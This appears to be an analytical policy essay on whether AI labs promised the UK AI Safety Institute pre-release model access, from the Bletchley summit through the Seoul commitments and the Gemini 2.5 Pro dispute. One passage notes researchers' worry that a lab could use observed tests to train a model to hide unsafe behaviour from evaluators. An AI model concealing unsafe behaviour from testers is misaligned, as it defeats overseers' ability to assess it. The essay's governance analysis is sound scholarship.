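The chair's statement on testing is the weakest of the five November records. The participants recognise, note, acknowledge, welcome and express a shared ambition, but the words "agree", "commit" and "access" never appear. Developers "have responsibility" to devise and conduct safety tests, which leaves the testing to them. Only the governments have definite plans: they intend to invest in testing, develop shared standards and exchange results. AISI appears near the end, as Britain's contribution. Its first milestone is to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, but the statement does not say how it will obtain those models.

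The chair's summary, from the same government on the same day, describes a much stronger agreement. According to its opening points, the companies and a number of countries agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The summary refers readers to the testing statement for details, but the phrase "state-led" does not appear there. Further down, the companies agree only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. A company could meet that commitment by using a private evaluator of its choice, and the commitment might cover only one new model from each company. The sentence about commitments to AISI comes after that.

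HCWS21 repeats both of those later sentences almost word for word, so it is not an independent record of what the companies promised. Scully, or the officials who drafted the statement, presented the government's existing summary to Parliament. This gave the claim more weight but added no company names, models or dates.

The commitment's wording is also ambiguous. The companies committed "to work with the Institute to allow for" testing before release. This could be a promise to let AISI test, or a promise to negotiate arrangements under which testing could happen. A company might keep the second promise through months of talks about security and legal terms without handing over a model.

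### Models "developed within their countries"

Even if every company had signed the testing statement, Britain's claim to test American models would be doubtful, because governments recognise in it their growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken for frontier AI models developed within their countries". These evaluations should follow local law and take place before and after release. Governments should work with others "with aligned interests" as appropriate.

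The natural reading is that each government has a role in testing the models its own industry produces. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection and xAI are American companies, so the US government would be responsible for seeing that someone evaluates their models. France would have the same role for Mistral. Britain's best claim would be to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The statement does not define "developed", and a model might have researchers in London, a training run in an American data centre and an owner in California. The verb is also imprecise, because a government can see that evaluations happen without conducting any itself.

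The next lines, however, make the passage "without prejudice" to the responsibilities and powers of governments in countries where companies deploy the models. Those governments must protect their citizens from critical national security, safety and societal risks. British people use American models in large numbers, so this reservation covers Britain. But "without prejudice" only preserves existing rights, and in November 2023 AISI had no legal power to demand a model. Britain kept its responsibility to protect its citizens and its freedom to legislate, but it gained no right to test the models.

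A later clause, in which governments plan to share evaluation results, where they can do so safely, with other countries where the model "will be deployed", fits this narrower reading. It describes a system in which the home government arranges the tests and its allies receive the findings. A country that expected to test every important model itself would have less need of such a clause.

The same statement also gives good grounds for the opposite view. It gives AISI the task of assessing the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024, and nearly all the companies likely to release such models were American. The participants welcomed AISI's creation, and they could hardly have expected it to test only Google DeepMind's models. Sunak's closing speech also supports this view, since it linked the testing agreement to the decision by Britain and the United States to set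 up an institute each.

The text as a whole allows Britain to test American models and implies that it will try, but doesn't oblige the American government or the companies to help. The drafters may have left the matter open because the countries present would not have agreed on anything firmer. The ambiguity has since become more important. When Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that such reviews would become "the sole province of Washington".

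### What the companies said on the day

On 2 November the government also published a press release launching AISI, with supportive quotations from all seven companies that had published safety policies. Companies normally approve their own quotations, but these companies may not have approved the rest of the release.

In the UK government's release, Microsoft's Brad Smith came closest to a promise, applauding the creation of an institute "with its own testing capacity" and saying Microsoft was "committed to supporting" it. Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services also used the word "committed", but about collaborating with government and industry in Britain and around the world. Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to helping develop workable benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection looked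 forward to working or partnering with the institute, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited about its launch. None of the seven mentioned access, unreleased models or testing before release. The release does not quote xAI or Mistral.

The omission is telling because the release said AISI would test new models before and after they came out, and an executive who had just promised to make that possible could easily have mentioned it. But executives usually supply quotations for government launches as a courtesy, and company lawyers tend to remove anything that sounds like an obligation.

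Anthropic's post of 5 November is more revealing because it is longer and the company wrote it for its own readers. It covers the Declaration, the plan for an international scientific report and the launch of AISI, but does not mention a testing agreement. The prime minister had called the event a landmark, so the omission is surprising, especially from a company that wanted governments to do more testing and was already letting British experts examine its models.

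### How the companies became signatories

In his closing speech, Sunak told reporters that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The press release gave a more careful account further down, in which governments and companies "recognised that both parties have a crucial role" in testing. Most coverage used the speech's version.

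City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported that under the agreement the UK government would test new models before release. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* said the companies signed a non-binding agreement to let "government regulators" inspect their technology, although AISI was not a regulator and the statement has no signatures. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, distinguished the Declaration from the testing text, but called the participants in the testing text "signatories" and left xAI off the list of companies.

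The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* made a subtler error. It said that "summit participants", which would include the companies, had signed the Declaration, and then listed an agreement for developers to submit their models to testing. AISI itself conflated the Declaration with the testing statement in a later summary, *First AI Safety Summit*, which said that world leaders and top companies agreed on the significance of the risks and "the importance of testing". The summary misstates who endorsed the Declaration, but its description of the testing statement is closer to the original wording than anything the minister told Parliament.

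Some reporters were more cautious. UKTN's *Rishi Sunak announces AI model test plan* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* called the agreement non-binding and accurately described the statement as acknowledging that governments and companies should both have a role in ensuring external tests. At the closing press conference, Sunak indicated that the arrangement would probably need a legal footing in the future.

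The coverage also left it unclear which companies had agreed to deepen Britain's access. In the speech they were only "the companies here today". In the Associated Press report *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection. UKTN's account of the privileged access covered the companies that had attended, including OpenAI and xAI. These lists are compatible if every company present had agreed, but the government published no list of its own.

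### Whether there was a promise to AISI

The case for a promise rests mainly on what ministers said. Sunak told the public in June that three labs had committed to give access, and Scully told Parliament in November that companies had made commitments to AISI. If Scully had knowingly invented those commitments, he would have been misleading Parliament in a statement that the companies could easily read and contradict. In his closing speech, Sunak also presented the agreement on access separately from the agreement on testing, which suggests that he was reporting something extra that the companies had told the government in person. Much of the summit took place behind closed doors, where an executive could have made a sincere promise that no official ever published. What Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about their work with the taskforce fits this account.

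The case against such a promise is that it does not appear in the documents the companies had most reason to check: the testing statement, the seven quotations and Anthropic's account of the summit. The government's stronger claims can also be explained without a separate promise. Ministers wanted the summit to look like a success, and an official summarising a vague consensus could turn "recognised the importance" into "agreed" and then into "commitments" without intending to deceive anyone. This explanation is more plausible because the chair's summary refers to the testing statement as the place where the plan was set out.

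Some companies probably did tell the government they would cooperate with testing before release, but in terms too vague for anyone to hold them to. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because Sunak named them in June and two of them later described giving some kind of access. It is much weaker for Mistral, whose only connection to the supposed promise is that it appears on the list of participants. HCWS21 attributes the commitments to "companies in attendance", which could mean all of them or just a few.

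Notes of the session, letters from the companies or earlier drafts of the testing statement might show whether the companies promised access. Without them, anyone who accuses a lab of breaking its Bletchley commitment is relying on the government's description of that commitment, because the testing statement contains no promise of access. Journalists began making that accusation in 2024, when they reported that labs had not given AISI the access ministers had described.

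## The 2024 reports that labs had not given the UK access

On 19 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to carry out the "landmark" testing deal. Of four leading labs, only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release. People who follow AI policy began arguing about whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken a promise, and a Commons committee soon took up the question. The dispute is hard to settle because the main claim came from unnamed sources, nobody has published the full terms of the supposed promise, and AISI has not broken down its totals of models tested.

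### What people expected before the report

By the time of the report, ministers were treating the agreement as a partial substitute for legislation. In December 2023 MPs asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, why the government had no AI bill planned. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), records her reply that a law takes about a year to pass, that the next models would arrive within six months, and that Britain had meanwhile secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing".

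The companies also seem to have believed that they had agreed to something. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that they wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. Digital Watch's summary of that story, *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, describes them as having voluntarily agreed to the tests. According to another summary, by China Daily, they had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results. The questions are useful evidence because they came from the companies, who assumed the tests would happen. But the sources were again anonymous, and a company can ask about the terms of a test without having promised to hand over every new model.

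In the same month, UK AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing of "advanced AI systems". It had 23 technical researchers at the time, so it could not have tested many models at once.

Two days before Politico's story, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether AISI had seen the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records her reply that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She declined to name the models because the information was commercially sensitive. Her answer did not address Clark's question about upcoming models, and it would have been accurate even if AISI had tested only one model before its release.

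### What Politico reported

Politico's central claim was that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and had not given AISI access to test them. It attributed this to "four people close to the matter", which could cover officials, lab employees or outside advisers, who would have had different reasons for talking to a journalist. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March and had yet to let the institute test any model before release. Google DeepMind had given AISI some access to Gemini.

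Anthropic's position therefore differed from that of OpenAI and Meta. A lab breaks a promise of pre-release access only when it releases the model without it. Anthropic had already released models without a British test, while OpenAI and Meta could in theory still have arranged one.

Later accounts left out this distinction. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models" before deployment. It concluded that the public should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited the Politico story as evidence that voluntary access does not work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It argued that testing means little unless a regulator has legal power to block a release.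 That may be right, but neither organisation added evidence about which models AISI had received. Most repetitions of the charge trace back to the Politico story.

### How Meta and Anthropic replied

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US AI Safety Institute. The newsletter summarised Meta's position as being that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. This overstates what Clegg said, and AISI had no regulations for Meta to comply with.

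The summit's testing statement partly supports Clegg's position, since it gives governments a role in testing models developed in their own countries. But Britain and the United States had agreed earlier that month to cooperate on testing, so Meta might have satisfied both institutes with one set of tests.

Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was working with AISI on how such testing by governments might work. Ministers had told Parliament that the companies would work with the institute "to allow for" testing, which is close to what Clark described, even though his comments sound like a refusal.

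Some of the difficulties in getting access were real. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed Sunak's announcement in June 2023. The government first asked for the models' weights. The labs refused because weights are their most valuable property and other governments would then have wanted them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface.

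Because the models would stay on the labs' computers, staff there could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company might use what it saw to train a model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would enter no classified information. For example, they could ask a model about a harmless virus that required the same skills as a dangerous one.

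According to the newsletter, unnamed people at the labs gave two further reasons for reluctance: testing might leak trade secrets, and it might delay releases. The concern about delays is a commercial objection to any testing before release, so a lab that held it should not have promised such tests.

Neither Clegg nor Clark is on record as telling Politico that his company had made no promise, and the lack of a denial became important in the argument that followed.

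### The search for the promise

As the accusation spread on social media, a writer on an online forum asked what the companies had committed to. News reports mentioned a "plan" from the summit but did not link to it. The writer eventually found what appeared to be the plan and saw no definite commitment by the named companies to submit future models to AISI. The writer was partly concerned that if critics attack labs over commitments they never made, labs will have less reason to keep their real commitments.

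Other participants thought that the companies had probably promised something. One recalled hearing this from many people in AI policy, including some at AISI. In the comments under the Center for AI Safety newsletter, one of its writers cited Sunak's closing speech and the government's press release, and argued that the labs had very likely agreed, at least verbally, to work together on testing. The writer reasoned that if the labs had agreed to nothing, they would presumably have told the reporters who asked them for comment.

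A sceptic replied that the informal agreement might have been only the summit session on testing, whose published statement contains no specific commitments. The newsletter's writer accepted that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had not violated the agreement. The writer also revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. Overall, the writer thought that the labs had probably broken the spirit of a handshake agreement, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating concrete written commitments.

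The officials' beliefs are better evidence than the newspaper coverage because some officials dealt with the labs directly. But an official who worked at AISI in 2024 may have learned of the commitment from the same speeches as everyone else. A belief shared by many people in government is not much stronger evidence than its original source unless some of them heard the promise themselves.

The labs' silence is also ambiguous. A company negotiating with AISI would have had good reason not to contradict Prime Minister Sunak in public, even if it thought he had exaggerated.

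Some participants argued that this silence was a fault because the labs surely knew that people in government believed they had promised access. A lab that leaves such a belief uncorrected gets credit for a promise it can later deny. Others objected that nobody can have a duty to rebut every rumour, and that the labs might have struggled to correct this one while still negotiating the terms. One proposed a narrower rule that a company should not deliberately encourage ambiguity about its commitments and then take advantage of it.

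The case for a duty to correct is stronger here than for an ordinary rumour, because ministers were citing the agreement in Parliament when asked why they had not legislated, and the labs stood to gain from the absence of a law. A lab could have corrected the mistake without embarrassing anyone by writing privately to the technology secretary, and one may have done so without the public knowing. Even if none did, showing that the labs left a false belief uncorrected would not show that they had broken a promise.

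One participant challenged the report more directly, saying they had heard privately from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that the Politico article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models before release. They could not say more, supposedly because information about unreleased models was secret. The claim is unconfirmed, and the participant was anonymous and named neither the second lab nor a model.

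### AISI's account in May 2024

A month after the Politico story, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the institute's own account. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote of "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and of "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing. The report names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". This shows that AISI's leadership believed there was an agreement, but collaborating on evaluations is a much weaker commitment than giving access to every new model before release.

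The report also confirms that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". The singular suggests that AISI had tested only one by then, because Hogarth would have had every reason to mention others a month after a damaging story about missing access. This fits Politico's account, in which only Google DeepMind had provided a model.

On the same day, AISI published its first test results, but these did not help resolve the dispute. They covered five models that were already public, which the institute identified by colour instead of name. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unknown whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

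Later that month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its own report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee wrote that the lack of access reported in the press would undermine AISI's mission "if true". It asked the government to state which models AISI had tested before release, which it had been unable to obtain and why, and to name any developer that had refused access. It said that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, wording that suggests MPs had no better text of the agreement than anyone else.

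Computer Weekly asked the technology department a similar question and received no response, according to its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The government replied to the committee in January 2025, after a general election had brought Labour to power. It withheld many details of AISI's work with developers as commercially sensitive, Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

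### The tests that followed

In June 2024 Anthropic gave AISI access to a new model before deployment, which Politico had reported it had not yet done. The launch announcement *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that the company had recently given AISI the model for "pre-deployment safety evaluation". AISI completed its tests and shared the results with its American counterpart.

AISI confirmed the test to the news service MLex. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) described this as only the second model AISI was understood to have received, "despite developer promises". By then, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied any. If that is right, OpenAI and Meta had still sent nothing two months after the Politico story, and the anonymous claim that another lab had already been sharing models in April was probably wrong. Hersey does not identify the source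 of this count.

The quality of the access is less clear. According to the model card, a technical document that accompanies a release, AISI tested a "near-final" version. In the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that the access must have been as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. But inferring the terms from Anthropic's silence is risky, since the company may have left them out for security reasons or at AISI's request.

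Anthropic's public tone had changed by August, when it signed a testing agreement with the US institute. Clark told MeriTalk that such work "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". That autumn the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what NIST describes as "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release.

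The table sets out what is publicly known about five models or model families that bear on the dispute.

| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Three unnamed people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic, March 2024) | No | Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) | Yes | Anthropic, confirmed by AISI |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, October 2024) | Yes, with the US institute | NIST |
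| o1 (OpenAI) | Yes | OpenAI's launch documents, according to TIME |

No Meta model appears among the named tests, although AISI could have tested one without announcing it.

### Sixteen models, then more than thirty

In November 2024, AISI's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI to test their most advanced models. In *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, Hersey (2024) treated OpenAI's involvement as news, which is understandable given the reports earlier that year.

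The total of 16 does not show how many models AISI tested before release. Ilott and Leung also wrote that AISI regularly evaluates publicly available models, which it can do without the developer's help. TIME counted "at least three" frontier models that AISI had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other 13 could have been a mixture of tests before and after release. If the total includes the five public models from the spring, at most 11 models were tested only before release, and the true number may be much lower.

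By October 2025 AISI had tested over 30 models, according to the minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament. That was at least 15 more than about 11 months earlier. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) repeated the figure in December as "more than 30 of the world's most advanced models". Neither source gives a breakdown.

The totals don't show whether a lab kept a promise of early access, because they leave out how many of its new models the promise covered and how many of those AISI received before release. If a promise covered six models, and AISI tested all six but received four of them only after launch, the lab would have broken its promise on four models. AISI could still accurately add six to its total.

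The totals also combine all the companies, so one lab could have shared nothing without the totals showing it. It is unclear what AISI counts as a model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its predecessor's name, so AISI may have counted the two versions as one model or as two. Even the figure of five public models from May 2024 is uncertain, because a later UK AISI post refers to results for four.

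The totals also don't show how long each test lasted or whether the filters were off. NIST's "limited period" could mean a few days or several weeks.

A missing test is equally hard to interpret. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that AISI chose which models to test by estimating their risk from factors such as the computing power used in training. If AISI did not test a model, the lab may have refused access, but the institute may also have lacked the staff or considered another model more urgent. The government would have to disclose which models AISI asked for, as well as which it tested, to show which labs refused.

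### Whether the labs broke a promise

The charge is strongest against Anthropic. In June 2023, Sunak named it as one of three labs that had committed to giving "early or priority access", and TIME later reported that the government had negotiated this wording with the labs. It also reported that the three chief executives had agreed in Downing Street to give access to models before release. Nine months after Sunak's announcement, Anthropic released Claude 3 without British testing.

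Even so, Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The negotiated phrase allowed for "priority" access instead of early access, and British experts had been testing Anthropic's models since at least November 2023. No known version of the promise sets a start date or covers every model. Anthropic then gave AISI its next major model within about three months of Claude 3. Anthropic was arguably late in doing what ministers had led Parliament to expect, but it did not break the published wording of any promise.

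OpenAI made the same promise in June 2023, but there is less evidence of what it did afterward. Politico reported on a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the claim that AISI had still received nothing from the company in June 2024 comes from one unattributed line. OpenAI had given AISI early access to o1 by the end of 2024.

The evidence that Meta withheld models is at least as good as for OpenAI, and Clegg more or less defended doing so, but the evidence that Meta promised access is weaker. Meta was not one of the three labs in Sunak's June announcement, so the claim that it made a promise rests on the government's accounts of Bletchley. UK AISI named Meta among the companies that had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The chair's summary and the statement to Parliament mention testing before release but do not name the companies. Critics can reasonably say that Meta declined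 to cooperate in the way Britain wanted, but calling this a broken promise requires evidence that Meta promised access before release.

Politico's factual claims have held up fairly well, since AISI mentioned only one test before release in its May report. The evidence that the labs promised access before release is weaker, and counting more tested models will not strengthen it. Officials negotiated the June 2023 wording with the labs, so there are probably drafts or emails, which might show whether the labs understood "early" to mean before release.

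## The Seoul commitments and the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next AI summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a month after Politico reported that three labs had not given AISI early access to their models. This time the host governments published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. The commitments are voluntary, but their wording is public, so later accusations can be checked against it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report.

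### Who agreed to the text

The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the government added more organisations on 7 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, puts the number added at four, and its lists imply that they were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

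The Bletchley chair's statement described what participants "recognised". In the Seoul text, the companies "undertake" to do certain things and, in the extreme case, "commit not to develop or deploy" a model. The text calls them "the undersigned organisations", but AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy made that September, has no signatures.

There is other evidence that the companies accepted the text. The government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes people from 13 of the 16 companies, all but Mistral, Naver and Samsung. Amazon's general counsel was "proud to endorse" the commitments, and Google DeepMind's general counsel called them an "agreement". Google has since told journalists that it is fulfilling them. There is therefore little doubt that a promise existed,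 which is much harder to establish for Bletchley.

The governments made their own agreements in Seoul and recorded them in separate documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists three outcome documents, and the companies' commitments are not among them. In the annex to the declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders acknowledged the Bletchley chair's statement on testing but did not add any company's name to it.

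### What the companies promised

The most definite promise was that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks from its frontier models. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would also describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

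Companies also promised to assess the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Another paragraph lists shortened versions of the 2023 White House commitments as "current best practices", including a promise to "publicly report" models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

In paragraph VII, companies promise "public transparency" on how they carry out the rest of the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

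Each company decides for itself what is appropriate to share, and whether its commercial secrets outweigh the public benefit of disclosure. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what the paragraph on sharing should mean in practice.

The commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. They also allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes the change and the reasons for it.

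The Seoul commitments do not promise AISI, or any other government body, access to a model before release. The omission is striking so soon after the Politico story. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a reporter asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the problems with access, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

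Official summaries again went further than the text of the commitments. The UK government said in a press release that developers would take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes when setting their thresholds. The text mentions home governments and other trusted actors, but not the institutes.

### How Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, ten months after the Seoul commitments, and presented it as its most capable model. AI companies usually publish a model card with such a release, but Google published its documents in stages.

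| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no model card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that more safety information is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that a card will come with the production launch |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after release |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages, 34 days after release |
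| 9 May | Google updates the card to cover a newer version of the model |
| June | Google publishes a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes the lawmakers' letter, and Google replies through the press |

Fortune made the first public accusation. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently breached the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. They also asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

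A week later, the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave benchmark scores and the results of five automated checks against an older Gemini model. It listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework among the work done "prior to release", but gave no results from them and named no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

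The expanded card included the missing results of Google's tests for dangerous abilities in four areas, including weapons and hacking. The model had reached none of the framework's "critical capability levels", but it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google wrote in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that revised versions of the model might reach the critical level within a few months, and that it was speeding up its countermeasures. The public had been using the model for more than a month before Google published any of these results.

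### The letter and the reply

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Volunteers for PauseAI, a campaign group, had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. News reports gave the number of signatories as 60, and the letter's page now lists 63. Of these, 36 are members of the Commons or the Lords and 27 are members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter was not an act of the UK Parliament or any of its committees.

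The signatories wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state which governments and independent organisations had tested each model and when. They wrote that "a month later, only a minimal 'model card' appeared", but did not mention the long section of test results that Google had added by then, or the technical report published in June. They were right that Google had left out details of outside testing.

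A Google spokesperson replied in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI. The spokesperson said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", which gives the impression that AISI had tested the model before release.

A Google spokesperson confirmed to TIME, which saw the letter before publication, that the company had shared the model with AISI, and named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the spokesperson said AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. This is reliable evidence even though it comes from a spokesperson, because Google had no reason to invent a fact that weakened its own defence. It does not show how long after release AISI received the model, or whether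 the institute finished its tests before Google dropped the "preview" label.

Both of these August articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024. The government published the commitments on 21 May 2024, and Fortune's April report gave the correct month. The companies made these promises a month after Politico reported the missing access, but a February date would put the promises before that report.

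### Whether Google had to publish at release

Google maintained that an experimental release came before the real launch. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the company released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and that it had already run safety tests on this one. The release was not very limited, since within days Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's account. The lawmakers' definition of deployment is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

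The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deploying a model but sets no date for publishing the results. Showing that Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March would therefore not prove the complaint about publication. It would mean that Google needed to have finished its risk assessment by then, which Doshi said it had.

There is some reason to doubt this. Bankston suggested that the missing results might mean Google had not finished testing. The April model card says the evaluations, including those under the Frontier Safety Framework, took place "prior to release". By 9 May, Google had replaced that phrase with a statement that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The change might mean that Google relied partly on the older tests when it released the new model. It might also be innocent,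 because the May card covers two versions of the model and describes a policy of testing at regular intervals.

In the Seoul text, the promise to "publicly report" covers only capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. It does not cover risk assessments, although TIME and Nolan both wrote that it did. Google's April card dealt with most of the promised topics. It did not list unsuitable uses, though the May card included six kinds of harmful content that Google tries to prevent. The White House commitments would be a better basis for demanding safety results, because they list safety evaluations among the contents of a report.

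The general promise of transparency in paragraph VII covers risk assessments. Google had published very little about its dangerous-capability tests before 28 April, though it eventually published a good deal. Its statements to Fortune and TIME did not claim that publication would have been dangerous or commercially damaging. A promise without a deadline still implies a reasonable time, and a warning about hacking is most useful when people start using the model. The 34-day delay was poor practice, but it is hard to call it a clear breach because the text sets no date.

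### Whether Google had to give AISI the model

The Seoul commitments did not require Google to give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, before or after release. Companies promised external red-teaming, which a private firm can do. Their risk assessments should consider results from outside evaluators and home governments "as appropriate", but this does not oblige a company to arrange a government test. When information is too sensitive to publish, the company should share it with trusted actors, but this does not require sharing the model.

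Britain may not even be the government that Google should inform. The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, and the official list names "Google", which is American, so Nolan and Kahn identified the United States as the home government. The British press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind", so Britain could argue that it also qualifies because DeepMind is based in London. The official list is the better guide because it is part of the text that the companies accepted.

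The late access is therefore not a breach in itself, but it was a change from Google's earlier practice, since AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. According to a parliamentary question, AISI later had early access to Gemini 3. Google's statement to Fortune was misleading, because AISI's checks after the release could not have informed the decision to release the model.

### Whether Google explained who had tested the model

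The lawmakers relied mainly on paragraph VIII, which gives them their best argument. In it, Google promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. When journalists asked in April whether the British or American institute had taken part, Google did not answer. The May card mentions "third party external testers" of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but does not name them, and it states that the section reports "solely on internal evaluations".

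The permission to withhold commercial secrets doesn't clearly apply to the promise in paragraph VIII. The permission is in paragraph VII and covers the commitments in paragraphs I to VI, and paragraph VIII has no exception of its own. The promise includes the words "if at all", so a company with no outside testers could comply by saying it has none.

The wording allows Google to argue that the promise concerns its models in general and does not require a list of testers for each release. It also does not require the exact testing dates that the lawmakers wanted. Even under that reading, Google needed to publish a general explanation. Its web page *Frontier safety* describes involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which explains very little. The fairest conclusion is that Google failed to keep this promise for about five months, until it gave the names to a journalist at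 TIME, and it did so only in response to a complaint.

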